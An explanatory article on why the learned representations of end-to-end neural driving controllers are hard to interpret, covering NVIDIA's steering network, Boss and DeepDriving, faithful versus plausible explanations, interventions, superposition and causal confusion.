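# Why the learned representations of neural driving controllers are hard to interpret, and what introspective explanations can show

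## What is a neural driving controller, and what counts as explaining it?

A driving controller is the part of a self-driving system that outputs steering, acceleration or a planned path. A neural driving controller does this with a trained neural network, which takes in camera images, often with other measurements, and passes them through a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. If a single network goes from sensor data to driving output with no hand-written stages in between, engineers call it an end-to-end model. In the older design, called mediated perception, software first recognises objects and lanes that engineers chose in advance, then applies rules or planning to them. Unlike the intermediate quantities in mediated perception, most of those in an end-to-end model have no names, which makes it hard to say why the car did what it did.

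Suppose a car with an end-to-end controller is driving down a quiet street and stops near a traffic cone at the kerb, although its lane is clear. The cone could have caused the stop, but so could the dark patch of new asphalt next to it or the van parked a little further on. The car had also begun to slow down before the cone came into view, which could have contributed to the stop or caused it. An explanation would have to establish which of these factors, alone or together, made the car stop.

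### From pixels to a steering value

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a small controller that a team at the chip maker NVIDIA trained to steer from a single front-facing camera. The team credits the idea to ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau built in 1989 to steer a car on public roads. NVIDIA's network outputs one number, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. This number is negative for left turns, positive for right turns and zero for driving straight. The team chose $1/r$ over $r$ because the turning radius of a straight line is infinite. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) reused the same kind of convolutional layers and gave the sizes needed to follow a frame through them.

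The input frame is a grid of 80 rows and 160 columns with three colour values per pixel, or 38,400 numbers. The first convolutional layer slides a 5 by 5 pixel window across the grid. At each stop it multiplies the numbers under the window by a set of weights and adds up the results, and a simple non-linear function usually follows. Each set of weights produces one map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The layer has many sets, so it produces a stack of maps, which the next layer processes in the same way. In the NVIDIA design, the first three layers move the window two positions at a time, which halves the height and width each time. After five layers, Kim and Canny's network produces a block of 10 × 20 × 64 numbers, which is 64 values at each of 200 locations, or 12,800 in all.

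Each location corresponds to a cell of 8 by 8 pixels in the original frame, but with the window sizes that Bojarski and colleagues give, its 64 values depend on a square about 60 pixels on a side, which is most of the picture's height. So the values at the cone's location also depend on the asphalt next to it.

The rest of a simple controller consists of fully connected layers, in which every unit computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. To train their convolutional layers, Kim and Canny added fully connected layers of 1,164, 100, 50 and 10 units after them, followed by a single output for the steering value. A controller that also brakes has a second output for acceleration and otherwise works the same way.

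To train the network, the NVIDIA team collected about 72 hours of human driving and kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in a lane. For each image, the training procedure compared the network's steering value with the human driver's and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference. To teach recovery from mistakes, the team added images shifted and rotated as if the car had drifted, and paired each with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Nobody labelled road edges or cones, yet when the team displayed the maps from the first two layers for a picture of an unpaved road, the outline of the road was clearly visible. The maps for a picture of a forest were mostly noise.

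A feature is any quantity that a system computes from its input. It is hand-designed if a person wrote its definition and learned if training produced it. An activation is the value that one unit takes for one particular input, so activations change with every frame as the car drives, while the weights stay fixed. A latent representation is the list of activations at some point between input and output, such as the block of 12,800. In a camera-only controller like this one, whatever in the picture made the car stop must have affected those 12,800 numbers. Their role is less clear because, as Bojarski and colleagues note, end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that steers.

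Newer controllers take in more than images. The model in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) also has a single camera, but it receives the ego state (the vehicle's own recent motion) and the intended route as well. The network encodes these two inputs as a list of 384 numbers, and four further processing blocks mix in information from the image. From the result, it generates a set of candidate paths, scores them and selects the one with the best score. With such inputs, the controller of the car at the cone may have kept braking because the car was already braking, rather than because of anything on the street.

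### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds a controller recorded inputs and scores its outputs against what the human driver did next. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive a real or simulated car, so they determine what the camera records next. Srikanth Thirumalai, in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but is "completely indifferent to your actions".

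The NVIDIA simulator responded only partly to the network's steering. It shifted each recorded frame to match where the steering would have put the car, so the car's position affected the network's input, but the other vehicles still followed the recording. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted six seconds as human driving. Ten resets in 600 seconds therefore gave an autonomy score of 90%. On real roads, the team reported about 98% autonomy for a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

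The difference matters for explanation because a model can score well in open-loop tests while making very little use of the camera. Gagvani and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which past ego motion alone was enough to do well on open-loop benchmarks. Past motion predicts well because, most of the time, a car does roughly what it was doing a second ago. Gagvani and colleagues' own model plans paths that lie on average 1.40 metres from the recorded ones, slightly closer than those of the three models they compare it with. They worry that it could rely on the same shortcut, so they route the ego state through one narrow entry point.

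### Who drives with end-to-end models in 2026

Tesla is the largest case. It moved its Full Self-Driving software to end-to-end networks with version 12. Elon Musk has claimed that the change replaced 300,000 lines of hand-written code, according to @IT's *生成AI×自動運転で注目のTesla・Waymo・NVIDIA 各社が目指す「フィジカルAI」は何が違うのか* (2026). Version 15 began to reach early-access customers in November 2026. In the release notes, quoted in techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Tesla claims upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network".

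The London company Wayve also builds end-to-end models and licenses them to carmakers. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026) reported an agreement to bring the system to future Mercedes cars within two years. Nissan plans to use it in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the most advanced and added that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions" (*The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers*, Reuters via TimesLIVE, 2026).

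Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is harder to classify as modular or end-to-end. It told Reuters that it combines end-to-end AI with rules and maps because end-to-end models alone cannot guarantee safety at scale. In its own post, Waymo rejects both extremes. It has merged many specialised modules into a few large models, but a separate AI-based validation layer checks every path they propose against physical limits and traffic law. In June, @IT classed Waymo as modular rather than end-to-end, which fits the company's own account poorly. NVIDIA's current design also combines approaches. A classical system and a reasoning model each propose a path and an arbitration layer picks one, according to the Japanese conference report *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026).

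Keeping separate stages doesn't by itself make the learned parts interpretable. A validation layer can reject a dangerous path without anyone learning why the driving model proposed it. It might well allow an unnecessary stop next to a cone, because the stop breaks no physical limit.

### Introspective explanations and rationalizations

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of explanation for a vehicle's behaviour. A rationalization justifies the behaviour after the fact, and a program can write one from the video and the controller's output alone. An introspective explanation is based on the system's internal state, and in their account it also represents causal relationships between the system's input and its behaviour. They want explanations to help users accept the vehicle and anticipate what it will do, and to let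 passenger and vehicle communicate preferences. They argue that rationalizations can help with acceptance but are less useful for anticipation and communication.

Their definition of introspective explanation makes two claims, that the explanation draws on internal state and that it gives causes, and the first can be true without the second. For example, Tesla's new dashboard display, Reality View, renders the street in real time from a virtual camera above the car. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) reports that a separate model of about 1 billion parameters generates the picture. It reads the same encoder features (the latent representation of the camera images) as the 3-billion-parameter model that outputs driving actions. Suppose the stopped car had this display and the screen showed the cone clearly. The picture would draw on internal state, but it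 would look exactly the same if the driving model gave the cone no weight. Tesla offers Reality View as a display, not as an explanation. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, describes it as showing where the car is planning to turn or park, which helps a driver anticipate the next move but doesn't give the reason for it.

Whatever its origin, an explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a car stops near a traffic cone, but a dark patch on the road caused the stop. "The car stopped because of the cone" would be plausible but false. Naming the dark patch would be faithful, though a passenger might well not believe it. A rationalization can also be faithful by luck, when the most convincing guess happens to be right.

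Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because one can ask people whether an explanation is plausible, but there are no known correct answers against which to check whether it is faithful. Kim and colleagues score their system against explanations from annotators who watched recordings of other people driving, and they concede that these explanations are often rationalizations themselves. Agreement with them is evidence of plausibility, which isn't enough for an engineer. If the asphalt made the controller stop and the engineer retrains it to ignore cones, the car will still stop at the next repaired road.

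### Present in the network, or used by it

Suppose an engineer trains a small second model to tell, from the 12,800 activations alone, whether a cone is in the frame. Even if that model is right every time, its success shows only that the representation contains information about the cone, not that the controller uses it.

A toy controller makes the gap plain. Let $c$ be 1 when a cone is in view and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the same for a dark patch, and let the braking command be

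$$b = 0.1 + 0 \cdot c + 0.8 \cdot p$$

Anyone can read both $c$ and $p$ from the internal state. The cone has no effect on braking, but road crews put cones next to fresh repairs. Suppose a patch is present in nine out of ten frames with a cone and one out of ten without. Average braking is then 0.82 with a cone in view and 0.18 without. Someone who studied only recorded drives would find that the representation includes the cone and that the cone predicts braking very well, and would wrongly conclude that the cone causes braking.

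An intervention would help here, but more recordings of the same kind won't. To intervene is to change one input or internal quantity, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the output changes. In a frame that has both cone and patch, setting $c$ to 0 leaves $b$ at 0.9, while setting $p$ to 0 instead lowers $b$ to 0.1.

Kim and Canny intervened on the input of a real controller. Their network assigns weights to regions of the image, and some heavily weighted regions, such as trees and bushes where road signs often stand, looked like reasons for the steering. They set the pixels in one region at a time to zero, reran the network, and discarded the regions that had no effect on its output. Some heavily weighted regions had no effect, even though the weights came directly from the controller's internal state. Gagvani and colleagues make a similar criticism of driving models that produce extra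 outputs, such as a map of occupied space. They argue that these outputs help people understand what can be extracted from the representation, but don't identify the features the planner uses to generate or select a path. Their own tests use pairs of images that differ by one edit, such as a change to a traffic light's state, while past motion and route stay the same. They also raise or lower single internal quantities and recompute the path.

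For the stopped car, an engineer could do the equivalent by painting out only the cone, then restoring it and painting out only the asphalt, then restoring the original image and substituting the ego state of a car at steady speed. The results would still need careful interpretation. The controller may react to the blacked-out rectangle, which is itself a strange object on a road. If removing the cone releases the brakes, the engineer knows that the cone mattered, but not whether its colour, shape or position did. If the cone and the asphalt are each sufficient to stop the car, removing either one alone changes nothing, and both will seem irrelevant until someone removes them together.

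## What makes hand-designed features easy to inspect?

An engineer who wants to know why a mediated-perception car stopped can usually start by reading its log, because people chose and named the quantities that the software computes. Kim and Canny give Boss as one example of this design. Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars held by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes its software and several of its mistakes.

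### How Boss decided when to go

Boss's perception software combined data from lasers, radars, cameras and satellite positioning into a list of moving vehicles, a grid map of static obstacles, and the car's position relative to the road. Each entry in the vehicle list held values such as position and speed, plus two yes-or-no flags. The software set the "observed moving" flag once an object had moved for about 0.4 seconds, and cleared it only after the object had stood still for about 10 seconds. An object that had never moved and wasn't fully on the road was probably a parked car, so the rule for following traffic ignored it.

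That rule kept a gap of at least

$$d_{\text{desired}} = \max\left(\frac{\ell}{10}\,v,\; d_{\min}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is one vehicle length, $v$ is Boss's speed in miles per hour and $d_{\min}$ is a fixed minimum. At 30 mph, the gap is three vehicle lengths.

To cross moving traffic from a stop, Boss needed a window of

$$T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{action}} + T_{\text{delay}} + T_{\text{spacing}}$$

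which adds up the time to get through the junction from a standstill, the longest delay in Boss's own system and a safety margin between vehicles. For each approaching vehicle, the software divided its distance from the crossing point by a pessimistic estimate of its speed. Boss could go once the earliest arrival time in every relevant lane had exceeded $T_{\text{required}}$ for a full second. Suppose the required window is 7 seconds and a car is 60 metres away at 10 metres per second. It will arrive in 6 seconds, so Boss waits. Anyone who asks why gets the answer that 6 is less than 7, and can go on to check whether the other car really was 60 metres away.

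### Tracing a wrong steering command

Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, give a lane-keeping rule that is short enough to work through by hand:

$$s = C\left(\theta - \frac{d}{w}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the steering command, $\theta$ is the angle between the car's heading and the road in radians, $d$ is the distance from the lane's centre line, $w$ is the road's width and $C$ is a coefficient that depends on driving conditions. In this example, $C$ is 1 and a positive $s$ means steering left. The angle $\theta$ is positive when the car points to the right of the road's direction, and $d$ is positive when the car is left of centre.

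A car on a single-lane road 4 metres wide is 0.4 metres right of centre and points slightly to the right. It should steer left. Instead it steers further right, and an engineer compares the log with measurements made on the road:

| Quantity | Logged | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Heading error $\theta$ | 0.02 rad | 0.02 rad |
| Distance to left marking | 0.8 m | 2.4 m |
| Distance to right marking | 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
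| Offset $d$ (half of right minus left) | +0.4 m | −0.4 m |
| Road width $w$ | 4 m | 4 m |
| Command $s$ | −0.08 | +0.12 |

The rule's arithmetic is correct, since 0.02 − 0.4/4 is −0.08. The heading and the width are also right. The offset is wrong because the software computes it from the two marking distances, and only the left one is wrong. Changing only that distance, from 0.8 to 2.4, turns the command into +0.12. The engineer then looks at the picture 0.8 metres to the left of the car and finds a crack in the asphalt, which Chen and colleagues list among the things lane detectors mistake for markings.

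The search was short because each quantity has a written definition and a unit, so someone can check its value with a tape measure. Each also has a known place in the rule, so the engineer could work out what a wrong value would do before testing it. The engineer could also have spotted the error from the log alone, because the distances to the two markings should add up to the road's width of 4 metres, but they added up to 2.4. And because the formula contains $d$, the engineer could be sure that the controller used the offset as well as computing it.

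Boss's team traced real faults in much the same way. Their software could record every message between modules and replay it later as if it were live. In one qualifying run, Boss stopped at a corner for about 20 seconds and then crossed the centre line. The replay showed the predicted path of another vehicle running into Boss's lane. The team had drawn the inner lanes wrongly while correcting the road map from aerial pictures. Boss didn't need those lanes to navigate, but it used them to predict where other cars would go. In the final, Boss swerved and almost hit a concrete wall because the tracker had briefly given an oncoming vehicle the wrong orientation. Later it failed to follow another car away from a stop line because one routine was checking its goals against an out-of-date list of moving obstacles. That fault caused a 2.7-kilometre detour, and Urmson and colleagues were able to explain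 it in a paragraph.

### Where hand-designed quantities stop being readable

A feature can have an exact definition and still be hard to read. GIST, a hand-designed summary of an image, divides the picture into a 4 by 4 grid and records how strongly edges and textures of various sizes and directions occur in each cell. Every number in it has an exact formula, but nobody can look at the list and see that the lane marking is 1.5 metres away. Chen and colleagues had to train 19 small statistical models to convert GIST into driving quantities, and the results were poor. The average error for the distance to the car ahead was about 13 metres, against 8.6 metres for a neural network trained on the same images. An engineer couldn't check a suspect GIST value by measuring something on the road, so it is hardly easier to inspect than a learned activation.

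Rules also become opaque when there are enough of them. Boss had five recovery routines for when its normal planning failed. During qualifying, it came up behind two cars parked at the edge of the road. They weren't far enough into the lane to count as stopped vehicles, so the job of avoiding them fell to the motion planner, whose cautious settings left no room to pass. That triggered the recovery system, where a bug placed the next goal about 30 metres behind the car, and Boss began to reverse. DARPA paused the car, which happened to clear the recovery system's memory, so when Boss reached the parked cars again, the same software produced a correct goal further down the road. Every variable involved had a name, but explaining why Boss reversed only the first time still required knowing about a threshold, a setting, a bug and a side effect of the pause.

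Readable parts make a failure easier to explain afterwards than to rule out in advance. Urmson and colleagues concede that recovery added a lot of complexity. They also knew of no formal method for establishing whether a vehicle interacting with the outside world behaves correctly, so they relied on a playbook of more than 250 driving events and on unscripted traffic.

The third limit is that the log can only record distinctions the software makes. Boss's software classed an object as a vehicle if it had moved recently and was in a lane or a car park. This was its only test, so Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. The cone at the kerb on the quiet street would have been a few occupied cells in the obstacle map. The log might show that those cells left too little room for a path, which would explain the stop well. It couldn't show whether the car treats cones differently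 from dustbins, because the software had no variable for either.

### DeepDriving: a network that outputs named quantities

Chen and colleagues kept the readable rule but used a neural network for perception. The network has 13 outputs: the heading angle, seven distances to lane markings and five distances to cars ahead. Some of the distances apply only when the car is in a lane, and others only when it is straddling a marking. They trained the network on 484,815 screenshots from about 12 hours of human driving in TORCS, a racing game that supplies the correct value of every output. A hand-written controller takes the 13 numbers and the car's speed, and steers with the rule above. When the car comes up behind another, the controller moves it to the left lane if that is free, to the right lane if only that one is free, and otherwise slows it down.

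Named outputs can show which part of the perception is weak. On test tracks, the average error was 0.033 radians (just under 2 degrees) for heading and about 16 centimetres for the markings of the car's own lane, but 4.7 metres for the car ahead and 8 metres for a car in the lane to the right. The estimates get noisier beyond 30 metres, where another car is a tiny spot in a picture 280 pixels wide. That range was good enough because the controller never drove faster than 72 km/h in the tests.

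However, only the outputs of the network's last layer have names. If the car brakes on an empty road because the distance ahead reads 12 metres, an engineer can use the log to find which variable is wrong, as in the lane-keeping example, but not what in the picture made the network output 12.

Kim and Canny criticise this design because, they say, the intermediate layer reduced control accuracy by 40% or more. They don't explain how they arrived at the figure, and nothing in *DeepDriving* matches it. Chen and colleagues never measured steering accuracy with and without the named outputs. They did compare their system with a network they trained to go straight from image to steering. Their system drove in the game without a collision, while the direct network followed empty tracks easily but drove erratically in traffic and often hit the car in front. This doesn't show that named quantities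 improve driving, because the direct network had little more than 80,000 training images for driving in traffic and no hand-written logic for overtaking. But the 40% figure shouldn't count against named quantities either unless someone can find its source.

Their other complaint, that the 13 quantities are a limited and ad hoc vocabulary for explanations, is much stronger. None of the 13 represents a cone, a pedestrian or a traffic light. A car that drives by these numbers alone can react to a cone only if the network misidentifies it as something else.

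### Labelled outputs beside the planner

Larger networks now output many more named quantities, but the planner often doesn't base its driving on them. UniAD (2023) combines detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasts, occupancy prediction and planning in one network. Occupancy prediction maps which patches of ground other road users will cover over the next few seconds. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it trained all these tasks to serve the final plan rather than as separate goals. Each labelled output has a definition, a unit and a correct value, like an entry in Boss's vehicle list.

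When a learned driving network outputs a box around an object, that box may have no known role in how the network plans. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), UniAD's modules pass information to each other as queries, which are lists of learned numbers. A box on the engineer's screen needs perhaps seven numbers for position, size and heading, while the query behind it might have 256. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) compared several such networks and found that the planners of UniAD and a similar network, VAD, read queries of this kind, while that of a third, OccNet, relies on the final outputs. (UniAD's planner also uses the predicted occupancy map, so that output does have a known role.) When the planner reads the query, the box can be accurate while the plan depends on something else in the other numbers. Or the detector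 may be only 40% confident about a cone and draw no box, while the planner brakes because the query still contains information about the cone.

Engineers have a good reason to build networks this way, because compact outputs lose information. A threshold or filter discards whatever doesn't pass it, and the planner can't recover it. But the discarded information also doesn't appear on the screen.

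PARA-Drive goes furthest in making its modules independent. They all run in parallel from one shared latent representation, a grid of features laid out as if seen from above, and none depends on another's output. Weng and colleagues point out on their project page that modules can therefore be switched off while driving. This makes the network nearly three times as fast, and they say it doesn't compromise interpretability. But this is a strange kind of interpretability, because if the planner takes nothing from the map or the motion forecasts, the car would follow the same path without them.

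The labels do matter during training. Weng and colleagues found that their parallel design needed motion forecasts, occupancy and mapping together to plan as well as the best existing networks, and that without mapping the planned path could drift off the lane or road. So learning to draw maps improved the shared features. This helps explain how the network came to drive as it does, but it doesn't show whether the lane line on the screen affected the path in a particular frame.

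Good planning scores don't show that a network uses its own labelled outputs. Weng and colleagues retested AD-MLP, a simple model with no perception, on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. Its paths were on average 0.56 metres from the human driver's, against 0.83 for UniAD and 0.78 for VAD, which both use perception. This was largely because most of the recordings show cars going straight. On 686 harder frames with turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94%, against 0.15% for UniAD and 0.34% for VAD. Perception clearly helps on those frames, but nobody could tell from the average distance if a network ignored its labelled outputs on straight roads.

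In *DriveTransformer* (2025), the queries for road users, the map and the plan exchange information at every block of the network, so there is no single point at which the detected cone enters the plan. *UniTeD* (2026) generates perception and plan together. In its tests, this raised a combined driving score called PDMS by 2.8 points over a version that kept them separate. That score is an average over many scenes, so an engineer can't use it to determine whether the cone's box affected one particular stop.

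To find out whether the plan depends on a labelled output, the engineer has to change that output. In a design like OccNet's, the engineer can erase a traffic cone from the occupancy prediction, rerun the planner and see whether the car still stops. In PARA-Drive the same edit can't affect the plan, because the planner doesn't take the prediction as input. The engineer would have to edit the shared features instead, which have no labels.

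## Why do learned features come without human meanings?

The shared features in a network like PARA-Drive have no labels because nobody wrote any. An engineer can sometimes add labels afterwards by studying the units one at a time and working out what each responds to. But ordinary training doesn't favour units that people can label, and the attempt can fail for several independent reasons.

### The loss only scores the output

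Training reduces a number called the loss, which for the NVIDIA network was the squared steering error. The layers between the camera image and the output affect the loss only through the final steering value. Two networks that steer identically on every frame therefore have the same loss, even if only one has a unit for the left road edge.

There are infinitely many such networks. Suppose a layer outputs a list of numbers $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by weights $W$. Choose any matrix $R$ that mixes the numbers in $h$ in a way that another matrix, $R^{-1}$, can undo. Then replace $h$ by $Rh$ and $W$ by $WR^{-1}$:

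$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = W(R^{-1}R)h = Wh$$

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input. It is also no larger, because multiplying the earlier layer's weights by $R$ makes that layer produce $Rh$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this argument to explain why it makes no sense to study the individual numbers in a word embedding, the list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word.

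The toy controller from earlier shows what the change does to an explanation. It braked by $b = 0.1 + 0 \cdot c + 0.8 \cdot p$, where $c$ stood for a cone and $p$ for a dark patch. Replace the two units with their sum $u = c + p$ and their difference $v = c - p$. The same braking command is now

$$b = 0.1 + 0.4\,u - 0.4\,v$$

With a cone and no patch, $u$ and $v$ are both 1, their contributions cancel, and $b$ is 0.1. With a patch and no cone, $v$ is −1 and $b$ is 0.9. The car brakes as before, but in the first version one unit represented cones and wasn't connected to the brakes, while in the second both units respond to cones and both are connected to the brakes. An engineer who read the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that cones affect the braking. More training data wouldn't favour the first, more readable version, because both versions have the same loss on any data.

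This argument holds only if the layer is linear. Most layers in a controller apply a non-linear function to each unit, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, the next layer cannot undo the mixing. Suppose two units have the values 1 and −2, which the ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If the layer computes their sum and difference instead, it gets −1 and 3, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 3. Undoing the mix then gives 1.5 and −1.5 instead of 1 and 0, so the car would steer differently.

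Only two kinds of change to a ReLU layer leave the network's outputs exactly the same whatever the weights are. One is reordering the units, and the other is multiplying a unit by any positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Because the scale is arbitrary, an activation of 7 doesn't stand for 7 metres or 7 of anything else, unlike a distance in Boss's log. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its individual units are special in a way that arbitrary mixtures of them aren't. This makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it.

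Convolutional layers with ReLUs have a privileged basis, but according to Elhage and colleagues, the running list of numbers that a transformer passes from block to block does not. Gagvani and colleagues' planner keeps its 384 numbers in such a list, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to mean more than a mixture of several.

### One property, many units

Even in a ReLU layer, a property can be spread over several units. A car's offset $d$ from the lane's centre is positive on one side and negative on the other, but a ReLU can't output a negative number. A network can represent $d$ with two units, $\text{ReLU}(d)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-d)$, and the next layer can recover it by subtracting the second from the first. Each unit then represents the offset on only one side of the centre. Elhage and colleagues found such pairs in a small network trained to compute absolute values, with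 one unit for the positive side of each input and another for the negative side.

Convolution spreads a pixel's influence much further. In Kim and Canny's network, each of the 200 locations depends on a 60-pixel square of the image, and neighbouring squares are offset by only 8 pixels. A single pixel of the cone can therefore affect roughly 50 locations, or over 3,000 of the 12,800 activations. As the car approaches, the cone moves across the image and affects a different set of activations.

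In a distributed code, each property corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of the patterns for many properties. Testing single units is therefore misleading. If the information about a cone is spread over 3,000 activations, setting any one of them to zero may barely change the braking, even when the car is braking because of the cone.

A distributed code can still be orderly. Elhage and colleagues work with the hypothesis that each feature has a direction, a list of weights with one per unit. Under this hypothesis, the activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the hypothesis at best a useful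 approximation, which may break down outside toy settings. Even if it holds exactly for a controller, the engineer still has to find the cone's direction among infinitely many others.

### Three features in two dimensions

If a layer has at least as many units as features and every feature has an independent direction, some change of basis will give each feature its own unit, and the engineer only has to find it. But a network can also store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In that case, no change of basis can give every feature its own unit.

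Suppose a layer has only two units, with no ReLU of their own, and later layers need to know about three things: a cone, a cyclist and a fallen branch. Each is either present (1) or absent (0). For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement puts the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{cone}} = (1,\ 0) \qquad w_{\text{cyclist}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad w_{\text{branch}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

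The network stores a scene by adding the directions of the features present in it. It reads a feature by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the two products and applying a ReLU.

If only a cyclist is present, the units have the values −0.5 and 0.87. Reading the cyclist gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which is correct. Reading the cone gives −0.5, and so does reading the branch (0.25 − 0.75), but both should be 0 because neither is present. These false readings are called interference, and they occur because the directions overlap. Here the ReLU removes them by changing −0.5 to 0.

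| Scene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cone, cyclist, branch before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Branch | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cone and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a cone and a cyclist appear together, the cone adds 1 to its own reading and the cyclist subtracts 0.5, leaving 0.5. The cyclist's reading is also 0.5. The ReLU doesn't change these readings because they are positive. If a later layer brakes only for readings above 0.6, the car will stop for a cone or a cyclist alone but not for the two together. When all three objects are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is 0, the same as for an empty road.

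Training can still produce the triangle, despite these errors, when the features are rare enough. Suppose each of the three is present in 5% of frames, independently of the others. A network that gives the cone and the cyclist a unit each and ignores the branch has a squared error of 1 in every frame with a branch, so 0.05 on average. The triangle has no error when one thing is present, a squared error of 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are, for an average of about 0.004. If each were present in half of all frames, the triangle would be worse, with an average error of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for the network that ignores the branch. Without the ReLU, the triangle would have a squared error of 0.5 even when only one thing was present, and ignoring the branch would be better at any frequency. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than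 it has dimensions.

Unit 1 rises for cones and falls equally for cyclists and branches. Unit 2 rises for cyclists, falls for branches and ignores cones. Both are polysemantic neurons, meaning single units that respond to several unrelated things. Changing the basis doesn't help, because each of the three features has to affect at least one of the two units, so some unit must respond to at least two features.

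The same overlap affects the weights. In the triangle, the effective connection from the cyclist to the cone's reading is −0.5, although cyclists have no bearing on whether there is a cone. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider such connections a central issue for explaining a model in general, beyond its behaviour on one example.

Elhage and colleagues trained many small networks to see when this happens. When five features were always present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Another experiment used ten features and a hidden layer of five ReLU units. When the features were common, each unit represented one of them. When each feature was present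 at most 4% of the time, every feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, and each unit belongs to four of them, so an engineer who sees one active unit has to check the others to find out which of four features is present.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a real layer of 384 numbers could represent far more than 384 features with little interference between any two.

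### What superposition would mean for a driving controller

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and says that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. However, a steering loss depends on how often a feature matters and how much it changes the steering, not on how dangerous a mistake would be. A child running out between parked cars is very rare in recorded driving, so training may well store that feature in a direction that overlaps with others, even though it is safety-critical.

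In the toy networks, features that often occur together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never occur together tended to get opposite ones. If this also holds in controllers, cones and fresh asphalt, which often occur together, should interfere very little. The interference would be worst between things that never appeared together in the training drives, so it would occur mainly in unusual scenes, where an explanation is most useful.

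It isn't known how much superposition occurs in real driving controllers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as a hypothesis in large language models, which have been studied far more than driving models. Finding polysemantic units doesn't settle the question, because they can form for other reasons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the causes included noise in the units and a training penalty that pushes activations towards zero. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, a study of recent end-to-end planners, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) assume, based on earlier research, that single neurons encode several unrelated features. Both they and Gagvani and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to look for the features' separate directions. I think superposition is likely in controllers, because many different things can appear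 on a street but each is usually absent. However, I'm inferring this from toy models.

### Causal confusion

A network can also learn features that no engineer would have chosen, because any feature that helps predict the human driver's next action lowers the loss, whether or not it is a reason for that action.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera whose view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so in the recordings the light predicts braking very well. A network that learns to brake when the light is on will have a low loss. On the road it will fail, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. With the dashboard masked out, the same network has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the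 car and drives well. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same case in terms of a hidden common cause, since the hazard on the road both makes the driver brake and turns on the light.

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and on Atari games, where they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. In Pong, the network given the number was better than the one without it at predicting an expert's moves in games it hadn't trained on, but it played worse.

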